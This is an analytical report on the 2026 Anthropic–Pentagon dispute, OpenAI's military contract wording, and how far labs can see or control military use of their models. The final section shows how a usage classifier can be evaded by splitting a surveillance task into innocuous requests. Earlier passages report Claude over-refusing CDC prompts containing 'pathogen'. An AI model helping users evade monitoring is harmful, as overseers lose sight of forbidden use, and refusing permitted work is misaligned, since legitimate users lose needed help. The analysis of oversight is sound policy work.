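The fear about Claude's design has some basis, because in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But Lin's order cites unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. Michael warned the court on March 17 that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but dropped that claim in a second declaration a week later. Lin has the better argument on this point, because a customer that can test a product, reject it and buy another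 has little need to declare the supplier a security risk.

Both cases may continue. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and it paused the appeal. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, while Lin's ruling protects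 Anthropic's other business.

### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic's own estimates are the main evidence of the cost, and most of them are forecasts.

| Loss | Size | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| The July 2025 agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | A ceiling on revenue, with profit unknown |
| Sales to defense contractors and related clients | 50–100% | Anthropic's forecast if all the measures took effect |
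| Total revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions" of dollars | The same forecast, including other federal agencies |
| A partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration | Part of a multimillion-dollar annual relationship | An actual switch to a competing model |
| Customer confidence | More than 100 worried enterprise customers | Inquiries, which may not have led to cancellations |

According to Reuters, Anthropic claims the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. That is hard to reconcile with the forecast given to Lin, which assumed that Anthropic would lose all its business with federal agencies and defense contractors. Lin suspended most of the measures after four weeks, so the forecast is better read as an upper limit than as Anthropic's actual loss. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon's own contracts have ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the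 department canceled them, but the government argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, made public on October 26, warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Legal liability makes the warning more credible than a remark in an interview, but it also encourages companies to list every conceivable danger. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that such warnings are routine, particularly among government contractors.

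Some of Anthropic's loss can't be measured in money. In February, OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models were running only on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, and an official told Axios that those companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses. The dispute forced the Pentagon to replace Claude, which gave those companies a chance to catch up.

### What it gained

The government argued in court that Anthropic had suffered little, citing April and June reports that its revenue and valuation had risen. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction had restored the company's position. The figures are also a poor measure of the benefits of refusing. Anthropic might have grown as fast or faster if it had signed, since customers also buy Claude because it works well.

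Limited evidence suggests that refusing helped Anthropic retain and recruit staff. A source told Axios before the break that some Anthropic engineers were uneasy about working with the Pentagon, so signing might have driven some of them away. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The refusal might make some of them easier to recruit, though supporting a competitor in court is weak evidence that someone would join it.

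Anthropic also won prominent allies. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists briefs in its favor from civil liberties groups, former military service secretaries, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges, and one brief for the government. The refusal did not end Anthropic's relations with the federal government. In April it discussed its new Mythos model with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

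Outsiders cannot work out the net cost from the public evidence, which fits both a large net loss and a net gain. They would need to know which customers and employees came because of the refusal and which ones left or stayed away. Anthropic's internal sales records could narrow the range, but the net cost also depends on how the company would have fared if it had signed, which even its executives cannot observe.

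### Would an insincere lab have refused?

The cost Anthropic expected when it refused matters more than the net cost today, because outsiders can use a refusal to tell sincere labs from insincere ones only if an insincere lab would have expected to lose by refusing.

Two days before Amodei publicly refused, Hegseth told Anthropic in person that the penalty would include a cutoff from other agencies and from the Pentagon's partners. Anthropic could not know whether he would impose it. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the Pentagon usually gives the supply-chain risk label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. Hegseth had also threatened to declare Claude essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger. An executive could reasonably have suspected a bluff or expected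 a court to block the penalty.

An illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose an insincere lab expects $100 million of profit from the contract and a further $1 billion of losses if the government retaliates. If it thinks retaliation 50% likely, it expects refusing to cost $600 million:

expected cost = 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 600

The lab would then refuse only if it valued outsiders' trust at more than $600 million. If it thought retaliation was only 5% likely, the expected cost would be $150 million, and refusing for good publicity would be much more tempting.

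An insincere lab could also have accepted the Pentagon's standard along with some reassuring language, kept the contract and told the public that its principles were intact. It might have preserved most of the value of a good reputation. Because Anthropic had this easier option, its refusal is fairly strong evidence that it cared about the two limits for more than their publicity value.

Anthropic's conduct after February 27 is harder to interpret. Holding out under punishment is informative if giving in would end the punishment, but Lin concluded from a government filing that accepting the terms on the last day would not have spared Anthropic the penalty. The company may have believed otherwise, since Hegseth had presented acceptance as the way to avoid it. Anthropic also kept negotiating after the penalty, and Lin's order does not include the terms of the draft that Michael considered "very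 close," so the company may have been holding its position or softening it.

### What the refusal leaves open

The evidence that Anthropic's refusals are sincere covers mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. There is almost no such evidence for foreign surveillance, offensive hacking or help with choosing targets for a human officer to approve, because Anthropic suffered no penalty over those uses. If anything, its other restrictions were negotiable, since it agreed to give up most of them. Amodei also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation that one of its executives had asked about.

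Outsiders should expect Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance to last longer than its limit on autonomous weapons, unless Congress changes the law that Amodei considers out of date. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons rested on what Claude could reliably do at the time, so a better model could remove it even if his values stayed the same. His objection to domestic surveillance grows stronger as models improve, because a more capable model can infer more from the same records.

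The refusal is also evidence about what terms Anthropic would sign, but it doesn't show whether the Pentagon obeyed the limits while they were in force. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

### Why signing does not prove bad faith

By February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for unclassified Pentagon work. An official told Axios that one of them had accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal on the day the government cut Anthropic off.

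A lab could sincerely prefer a safety stack to a usage policy, as OpenAI says it does, and still oppose mass surveillance. Amodei doubted OpenAI's sincerity, and in an internal memo that leaked to The Information, he called the safeguards in its deal "safety theater." But he was writing about a competitor within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, and the contract's wording is better evidence than either company's description of it.

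Google and xAI had less to explain when they agreed to broad terms, because Google had already dropped its prohibitions and xAI's are narrow. Their agreement may show what they are willing to sell, but it cannot show that they lied about a refusal, because they had not made one.

A sincere lab might also sign because it cannot afford to refuse. Anthropic had a large commercial business and could pay for two lawsuits at once, but a smaller lab that depended on federal contractors might face bankruptcy over the same limits. A sincere lab might also reason that it could do more good as a supplier, since the Pentagon would otherwise buy from someone less careful. Any lab that wants the money could make the same argument, so an outsider should give it little weight without some evidence that the lab has used its position to restrain the customer.

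### How punishment changes later signals

Judge Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of leading AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about AI's risks.

Fear of punishment makes refusals rarer and more informative. The earlier illustration assumed that 80% of sincere labs and 10% of insincere ones would give up a contract over surveillance. Suppose the threat of retaliation cuts those shares to 30% and 1%. Suppose also that it cuts the share of labs publishing a statement against surveillance from 95% to 40% among sincere labs, and from 90% to 10% among insincere ones. For an outsider who starts at 50%, the belief that a lab is sincere changes as follows:

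| What the outsider sees | Belief without retaliation | Belief with retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| The lab refuses the contract | 89% | 97% |
| The lab signs | 18% | 41% |
| The lab publishes a statement | 51% | 80% |
| The lab publishes nothing | 33% | 40% |

A refusal becomes nearly conclusive in this example, but the share of labs that refuse falls from 45% to about 16%, assuming equal numbers of each kind. The outsider usually sees a signature or silence, and learns less from either than before because many sincere labs are now too frightened to refuse. If the penalty were so severe that no lab refused, the outsider would learn nothing from a signature.

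Punishment could also bring a lab more business by making it popular. A company with few government customers and many buyers who dislike the administration might welcome a fight with it, even if the company cared little about surveillance. Outsiders should therefore give a refusal more weight when the lab depends heavily on federal business.

The two rulings would also give labs different incentives. If the government mainly punishes public criticism, as Lin found, a lab can protect itself by negotiating limits in private or declining work without announcing it. It might keep its principles that way, but outsiders could not tell it from a lab that had none. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning endangers quiet refusals too, because it treats the possibility that a lab will build its limits into the model as a security risk. A lab that can enforce its limits would then be in more legal danger than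 one that only states them, which gives labs a reason to avoid the refusals outsiders could trust most. If the full court reverses that ruling, refusing will become safer and more common, and each refusal will be weaker evidence of sincerity.

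## What do the military contracts say, and who can read them?

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work on February 27, 2026, the day the government cut Anthropic off. OpenAI said the deal preserved both of Anthropic's limits and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. If so, the Pentagon gave OpenAI the terms it had punished Anthropic for demanding. The full contract could settle whether this is true, but neither side has published it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes two paragraphs of it, published on February 28, and two more sentences that the company added on March 2 after a public backlash.

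### Weapons and other high-stakes decisions

The first published sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes," consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that these conditions barely narrow the permission. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful," the Pentagon decides what its operations require, and it could probably set the protocols too.

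The next sentence bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The ban therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control. Suppose the Pentagon wants a model to direct a drone swarm, and only the Pentagon's own policy requires human control of the swarm. The contract forbids the plan while that policy is in force, but would allow it if the Pentagon first rewrote the policy to remove the requirement.

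Existing rules give the clause little force. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) points out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but a government lawyer could argue that judgment is a looser standard than control.

The contract also covers other "high-stakes decisions" only if they already need a person's approval. OpenAI's public red lines contain no such exceptions. In them, OpenAI promises "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, which rules out considerably more than the published clause does. OpenAI replies that the contract is only one of its protections, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which its cloud-only deal doesn't allow.

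### Surveillance

The February text requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the main surveillance statutes and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence collection. It bars "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities." Almost any rule could make monitoring "constrained." Requiring analysts to enter a case number before searching millions of Americans' records would arguably be enough. The text also rules out domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of soldiers as police, and other laws permit it.

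OpenAI said the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* infers from the demand for "any lawful purpose" that the government considers such surveillance legal in some cases. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, told a user on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to acquire or analyze commercially available data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* calls this false, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report on such purchases and a 2021 disclosure that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant. Both support Tech Policy Press' inference. Mulligan's mistake matters because the February clauses forbid little that the law allows.

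The March additions are an improvement. They bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. They also record that the Pentagon understands this ban to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring," including with commercially acquired personal information. This addresses Amodei's concern about bulk purchases of such data.

The word "intentionally" weakens the protection. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map the contacts of an arms dealer in Istanbul, and the answer includes profiles of 40 people in Michigan. Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, warns in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the Pentagon could treat those profiles as a by-product of a lawful foreign task. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection, and the government has long maintained that it is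 legal. Tillipman says the contract needs to either define domestic surveillance to cover foreseeable by-products or include a procedure for handling them.

The ban also opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws," which could reinforce it or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman leans toward the second reading, because the agreement ties its limits to authorities that the government interprets. The published text also does not define "tracking," "surveillance" or "monitoring." Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would use the word "surveillance" for a model compiling dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point about the missing definitions still holds.

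It is not even clear whom the contract protects. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines individual "U.S. persons" as citizens and permanent residents. If the contract uses that definition, it leaves out a foreign student in Ohio, whom OpenAI's July 2026 principles would protect.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI has published no such clause, and Carson told The Intercept that he does not believe the contract contains one. There is also no public proof that anyone signed the March wording. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3 that the parties had agreed to it but had not formally signed. OpenAI has since said that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines.

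### Does the contract freeze today's law?

OpenAI says a change in the law would not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today." Mulligan said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that a court would apply the law in force when the Pentagon uses the system. They cite *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), in which the Supreme Court refused to enforce a couple's lifetime rail passes after Congress had banned free passes. They also cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which concerned savings banks whose contracts required them to follow "all applicable statutes." The Court read that phrase to include later statutes.

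*Mottley* supports their argument less than they suggest. In that case, Congress had forbidden what a contract promised, whereas the worry about OpenAI's deal is that the government will permit something the contract was meant to rule out. A customer can promise to do less than the law allows, as the Pentagon did when it first accepted Anthropic's restrictions.

Howard and Versweyveld's argument about drafting is stronger. Parties can tie a contract to the law as it stood on a certain date with a "freezing clause," which appears mainly in international investment agreements. The published text has none, and the procurement experts they consulted could not recall seeing one in a government purchase. The text does date Directive 3000.09 to January 25, 2023, but only in a sentence about testing autonomous systems before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy"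 without a date. The years in the surveillance clauses only identify statutes, which Congress has amended many times.

OpenAI's claim is probably wrong, judging by the published wording. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, concludes that the contract binds the Pentagon only to the law and to its own policies, which it can change. OpenAI may have an unpublished freezing clause, but it had strong reason to publish it when the criticism began. OpenAI's stated intention would be stronger evidence if the Pentagon had confirmed it in writing.

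### What can OpenAI do about a breach?

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract." But according to Tillipman, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, typically requires a contractor in a dispute to keep performing and seek money later.

OpenAI's deal probably falls outside that rulebook. A Pentagon notice on HigherGov, a contracts database, lists OpenAI's 2025 award as an other transaction agreement, a flexible deal for prototypes that is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. The classified work appears to be an amendment to that award. In such an agreement, the parties have only the termination rights and remedies they negotiated, within the limits of federal law. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) likewise says that a lab's rights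 depend on the contract's type and terms. OpenAI may have negotiated a strong right to terminate, but it has not published the clause.

Even a strong right to terminate would be hard to use. Termination withdraws the whole service, and it comes after the forbidden use has happened. A lab that terminated and then lost in court might owe damages, so ambiguous contract wording makes it more hesitant to act. The government might also refuse to give up the service. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

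OpenAI relies more on its safety stack, which could block a use before it happens. In a separate paper, Tillipman (2026) argues that this control could restrict the Pentagon more than the express limits Anthropic sought. But the published clauses do not establish which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful request. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government willing to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them," but that willingness is much weaker protection than a contractual right.

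The same conflict could spread to civilian agencies. The General Services Administration, which buys for them, has proposed a clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

### What a lawsuit brought out

The Intercept sued the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on its deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped with the suit and hosts the files. The government heavily redacted many of the files, which cover the July 2025 agreements and later amendments.

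The readable parts describe a close working relationship. All four labs agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on future models and join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. The Pentagon could also brief the labs on military missions and threats. Later versions added products for the labs to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

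All four agreements also mention refining models for "autonomous systems." Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the labs' red lines. The phrase alone is weak evidence of a broken promise, because it can cover software agents and unarmed vehicles as well as weapons. When it announced the awards, the Pentagon's AI office said they would help it develop "agentic AI workflows," meaning software that carries out multistep tasks (CDAO, 2025).

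The most relevant document is OpenAI's February 27 amendment, which covers classified networks. The government redacted everything under the heading "System Oversight." That section could give OpenAI the right to inspect logs, or it could leave all oversight to the Pentagon. The heading alone gives outsiders a very weak reason to have more confidence in the deal.

The released Google and xAI documents contain no such section, but they cover earlier deals than OpenAI's. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the two labs' equivalent classified-network documents, so we can't yet conclude that they accepted less oversight.

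### The "minimal refusal rates" document

One released document, labeled "P00003," appeared to contradict OpenAI's account of its safeguards. It was an expanded version of the 2025 agreement and required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models," which it defined as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates." The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes its reporters' attempts to find out whether OpenAI had agreed to this requirement.

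There was good reason to think OpenAI had signed the version with the clause. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, executed contracts, not drafts, and none of the released documents was labeled a draft. A separate page, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had accepted an expanded version of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon then confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract.

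Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested the document might be a draft but said he was unsure. He promised a full account of the error, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. The Pentagon had apparently not released it by early December 2026.

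OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed" to language requiring minimal refusal rates. According to Evans, the Pentagon proposed the wording, OpenAI rejected it and the signed agreement leaves it out. The Pentagon's spokesperson made a narrower denial, saying the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would also be true if the parties had signed the wording on February 6 and replaced it three weeks later. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same title about "Mission Models," but the government redacted all of its text.

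OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since an agency can easily pull the wrong version from a file. It also means that the Pentagon's request for a model that rarely refuses is no longer in dispute. Whether OpenAI ever agreed to it is unresolved. The Intercept is not a neutral party, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI could answer its reporting by publishing the correct page.

An outsider would normally trust a contract that the government had released in a lawsuit and its lawyer had confirmed. If the later denials are true, both safeguards failed here within days. The signature was on a separate page, and nothing public tied it to a particular text. A sworn statement from the contracting officer, attached to the complete signed copy, would be better evidence. When they sign, the parties could also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone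 alters a single character. Reporters who later obtained the contract could check that they had the right version, though a redacted copy would need its own hash.

### What Congress can see

In principle, legislators have better access. Members of the committees that oversee the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies can receive classified briefings, and a committee can subpoena documents. The exemptions that let agencies redact records for the public do not authorize them to withhold information from Congress, although the executive branch has long applied this rule only to committees, not individual members.

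Warren wrote to Hegseth on July 6, 2026, after the Pentagon had announced classified deals with eight companies. She said that earlier requests had brought no details of the contracts beyond the standard of "lawful operational use," and asked for answers to ten questions by July 20, in unclassified form where practicable. Several of them would test OpenAI's published claims directly:

- What is the full contract language for each company, and is it the same for all eight?
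- Did OpenAI's terms change between February 28 and May 1?
- Did the Pentagon offer any company terms that it had not offered Anthropic?
- Do the agreements allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance"?
- Does the Pentagon plan to change Directive 3000.09?
- Does it use AI to analyze commercially acquired data, or plan to?

If Hegseth answered yes to the question about incidental surveillance, he would confirm Tillipman's worry about the word "intentionally." If he disclosed a plan to rewrite the directive, that would test OpenAI's claim about frozen law. He appears not to have answered publicly. Warren sits on the Armed Services Committee, but her party did not control the Senate in 2026, so she needed Republican votes to issue a subpoena.

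A legislator who sees the text may be unable to describe it publicly. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly." Wyden had access to classified briefings but could not correct him in public, and the public learned of the collection only when Snowden leaked documents a few months later.

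Other members of Congress have since pressed for more oversight. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter from Democratic lawmakers who worried that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, which may have caused faulty operations. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill that would have the defense secretary create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Those reports would help outsiders only if the Pentagon or Congress published them, and even then they would be a poor substitute for the contracts.

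### The minimum an outsider needs

Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify its position only by releasing the contract. An outsider does not need every page, since prices, staff names and technical specifications rarely affect whether a promise binds. Five things do:

| What an outsider needs | What it would settle | What is public about OpenAI's deal |
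|---|---|---|
| The full operative text, signed and dated, with all amendments | Whether another clause weakens the published ones | Excerpts and a redacted amendment |
| Definitions | Whether a dossier built from purchased data counts as "surveillance" | No definitions of the disputed terms |
| The order of precedence | Whether "all lawful purposes" overrides the usage policy or the safety stack | OpenAI's statement that it controls the safety stack |
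| Audit rights | Who may inspect the records of use, and whom they may tell | The heading "System Oversight" |
| Remedies | Whether OpenAI may suspend service during a dispute, and at what price | OpenAI's statement that it could terminate |

The contract term that is easiest to overlook is the order of precedence, which sets which document governs when two conflict. OpenAI's public usage policy forbids weapons development, while its Pentagon contract permits all lawful purposes. If the contract ranks above the policy, outsiders can't rely on the policy as a limit on military use.

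The Pentagon has a reasonable case for hiding some details of an audit system, since they could help an adversary or a dishonest employee evade it. That reason doesn't apply to a definition of surveillance or a list of remedies, which would reveal nothing about any operation. If parts of the text must stay secret, a congressional committee or the Pentagon's inspector general could read the whole contract and state publicly whether it contains each of the five items.

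## Can a lab see how a military customer uses its model, and prove it to others?

A contract can give a lab the right to object to a forbidden use, but the lab has to find out about the use first. Its ability to do so depends mostly on whose computers run the model.

Suppose a military analyst has a table of phone locations that the government bought from a data broker. The analyst asks a model which phones were at a protest in Ohio on Saturday and where each one was overnight. Most people would call that domestic surveillance. The request could reach the model by at least five routes, and depending on the route, the lab can see all of the exchange, part of it, or nothing.

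### From the analyst to the model

When a customer uses the lab's own cloud service, requests go to servers that the lab owns or rents, so the lab can record the account, the prompt and the answer. It can also block the answer, close the account or replace the model the same day. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to Judge Lin's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Some business customers negotiate terms under which the lab keeps no copies of their prompts, but the lab still has more control on its own service than anywhere else the model runs.

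Secret work can't use the public internet, so it often goes to a classified cloud, a set of data centers that a company such as Amazon runs for the government. Anthropic supplied these systems with Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, swore that the company cannot see the military's prompts and can update Claude only if the government and Amazon Web Services approve. To change a deployed model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

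Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block a request. If the analyst's question about the protest produced a high score, Anthropic would not know, even though it had promised to refuse such work.

OpenAI claims much more control over its classified deployment than Anthropic had. It says that it runs the safety stack, can update the classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and can "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed." But its public account leaves out who reads the classifiers' alerts. A prompt typed on a classified network is normally classified too, so only cleared employees could examine it. They might be able to tell cleared managers at OpenAI what they found, but not reporters or most of their colleagues.

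Many military users reach a model through an intermediary's product. An officer types a question into Palantir's software, which may add documents and instructions before passing the text to Claude. Palantir can know which unit asked and for which project. On an ordinary commercial connection, the lab would see only the assembled text from Palantir's account, and on the Pentagon's systems Anthropic saw no prompts at all. The companies that ran those platforms were also the ones that had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so the company best placed to notice a breach depended on the Pentagon for contracts.

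An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet, and a classified cloud may be air-gapped too. The lab has least control when the customer also owns the machines, for example in a bunker or aboard a ship. Someone carries the model in on approved storage, and nothing comes out unless the customer sends it. The lab can supply a filter with the model, but the customer's administrator may be able to turn it off. A lab could keep the ability to shut the model off by requiring a license key that expires every 30 days. Customers would be hard to persuade after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, in which the majority worried about models shutting down during an operation.

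The last route is to download a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public. The lab then can't log how the model is used or shut it off, and can only set terms in a license. Llama's license forbids military use, with the exceptions Meta has made. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't restrict military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorized, but outsiders knew about it only because the researchers had published a paper. A license also does little to stop the lab's own government. Under US law, a copyright owner can sue a federal agency for compensation but can't get an injunction to stop the use.

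| Route | Who holds the logs | Who can update or switch off the model | What the lab can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own cloud | The lab | The lab | Prompts, answers and patterns across an account |
| Classified cloud, on Anthropic's account | The government's side | The government and its cloud provider, with new versions from the lab | Nothing directly |
| Classified cloud, on OpenAI's account | Not public | OpenAI controls the safety stack | Whatever its classifiers flag for cleared staff |
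| An intermediary's product | The intermediary and whoever hosts the model | The intermediary can cut off a user, and the host controls the model | At most, text from the intermediary's account |
| Air-gapped machines the customer owns | The customer | The customer | What the customer chooses to report |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model, if anyone keeps logs | Whoever runs the model | Nothing, unless the user reveals it |

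### How far to believe each lab

Anthropic had a strong reason to play down its control over deployed models, because the Pentagon had called it a potential saboteur and having less control would help its case. Axios reported that the company told the appeals court it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch." Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that it had offered contract language disclaiming any veto over operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, countered with a declaration that listed ways the company could affect its models before and after delivery and mentioned its cleared engineers. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon can give those engineers access and that they work under Pentagon supervision.

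Michael is right about the period before delivery. Anthropic decides how to train the model, and the Pentagon's testers could miss a tendency that appears only in rare situations. Anthropic has the better evidence about what happens after delivery, because Ramasamy made his statements under oath and the government did not rebut them in the California case.

This evidence helped Anthropic in court, but it also shows that the company can't vouch for how the Pentagon used its model, because it can't see the prompts.

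OpenAI, by contrast, had an incentive to overstate its controls. It was describing them to a public that suspected it of giving in to the Pentagon, and it was not under oath. Until OpenAI offers evidence that others can check, an outsider should trust its claims about those controls less than Anthropic's account of its own limits.

### Venezuela and Iran

The known facts about the Venezuela raid fit Anthropic's account. Anthropic would not have needed to ask Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude if it could have read the Pentagon's logs. The senior official who described that conversation to Axios said the Anthropic executive had seemed to disapprove, because people had been shot during the raid. Anthropic's spokesperson flatly denied this, saying the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, and had discussed them with partners only in "routine discussions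 on strictly technical matters."

Michael later said under oath that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a military software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He did not name the executive. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about the operation's ethics, its legality or Claude's ability to do the job.

There is no public record of what Claude did in the raid. It could have summarized intercepted messages weeks earlier or helped plan the assault. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, points out that AI's part in an operation may not be immediately apparent. A report that the military "used" a model is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone broke a promise.

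The executive's question also did Anthropic some harm. Michael's memo recommending the supply chain risk designation cited it as a sign of the company's hostility. This gives labs a reason not to ask their partners about a possible breach, even when they have no other way to discover one.

On February 27, President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, though he and Hegseth both allowed the military up to six months to phase it out. The United States attacked Iran the next day. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, writes that the Pentagon used Claude in the attack less than 24 hours after the ban. The Intercept says Central Command reportedly used Claude for "target identification" despite the ban. Given the phase-out period, these reports are better evidence of how much the military relied on Claude than that it disobeyed the order.

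Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether Claude was used in the airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. His answer is credible because Anthropic had sworn that it could not see the military's prompts, which also means he could not have ruled out that Claude was used. Nor could he have learned from Anthropic's systems if a commander had stopped requiring a person to approve each target, which would have crossed the company's red line on autonomous weapons.

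### What a classifier can catch

A usage classifier is a program, often a small language model, that reads a prompt or an answer and estimates how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system blocks the request or alerts a reviewer.

Rare abuses are hard to find this way. Suppose a military network handles a million requests a day and 100 of them serve forbidden surveillance. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. With a stricter threshold, it might catch only 50% but wrongly flag just 0.01%. Reviewers would then receive about 150 alerts a day, a third of them real, but half of the forbidden requests would go unflagged.

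False alarms also obstruct legitimate work. The Internet Governance Project attributes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's trouble with Claude to a restriction on the word "pathogen," which disease researchers can hardly avoid. The Pentagon reasonably worries about similar failures during an operation.

A better classifier would reduce these errors, but it can only judge what it is given, and the fact that makes a use forbidden is often missing from the text. The analyst with the phone data could split the job into three requests:

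- Remove the duplicate rows from this table of device numbers, times and coordinates.
- List the devices that were in area A on Saturday afternoon.
- For each of those devices, find where it stays between midnight and 5 a.m.

A delivery company could make the same requests to track its vans. The requests don't show that the devices are phones, that area A is a protest or that the owners are Americans. Targeting raises the same problem. A request to count the trucks in a satellite image could come from a relief agency or a bomber squadron, and if a person has to approve a strike, they do so after the model has answered.

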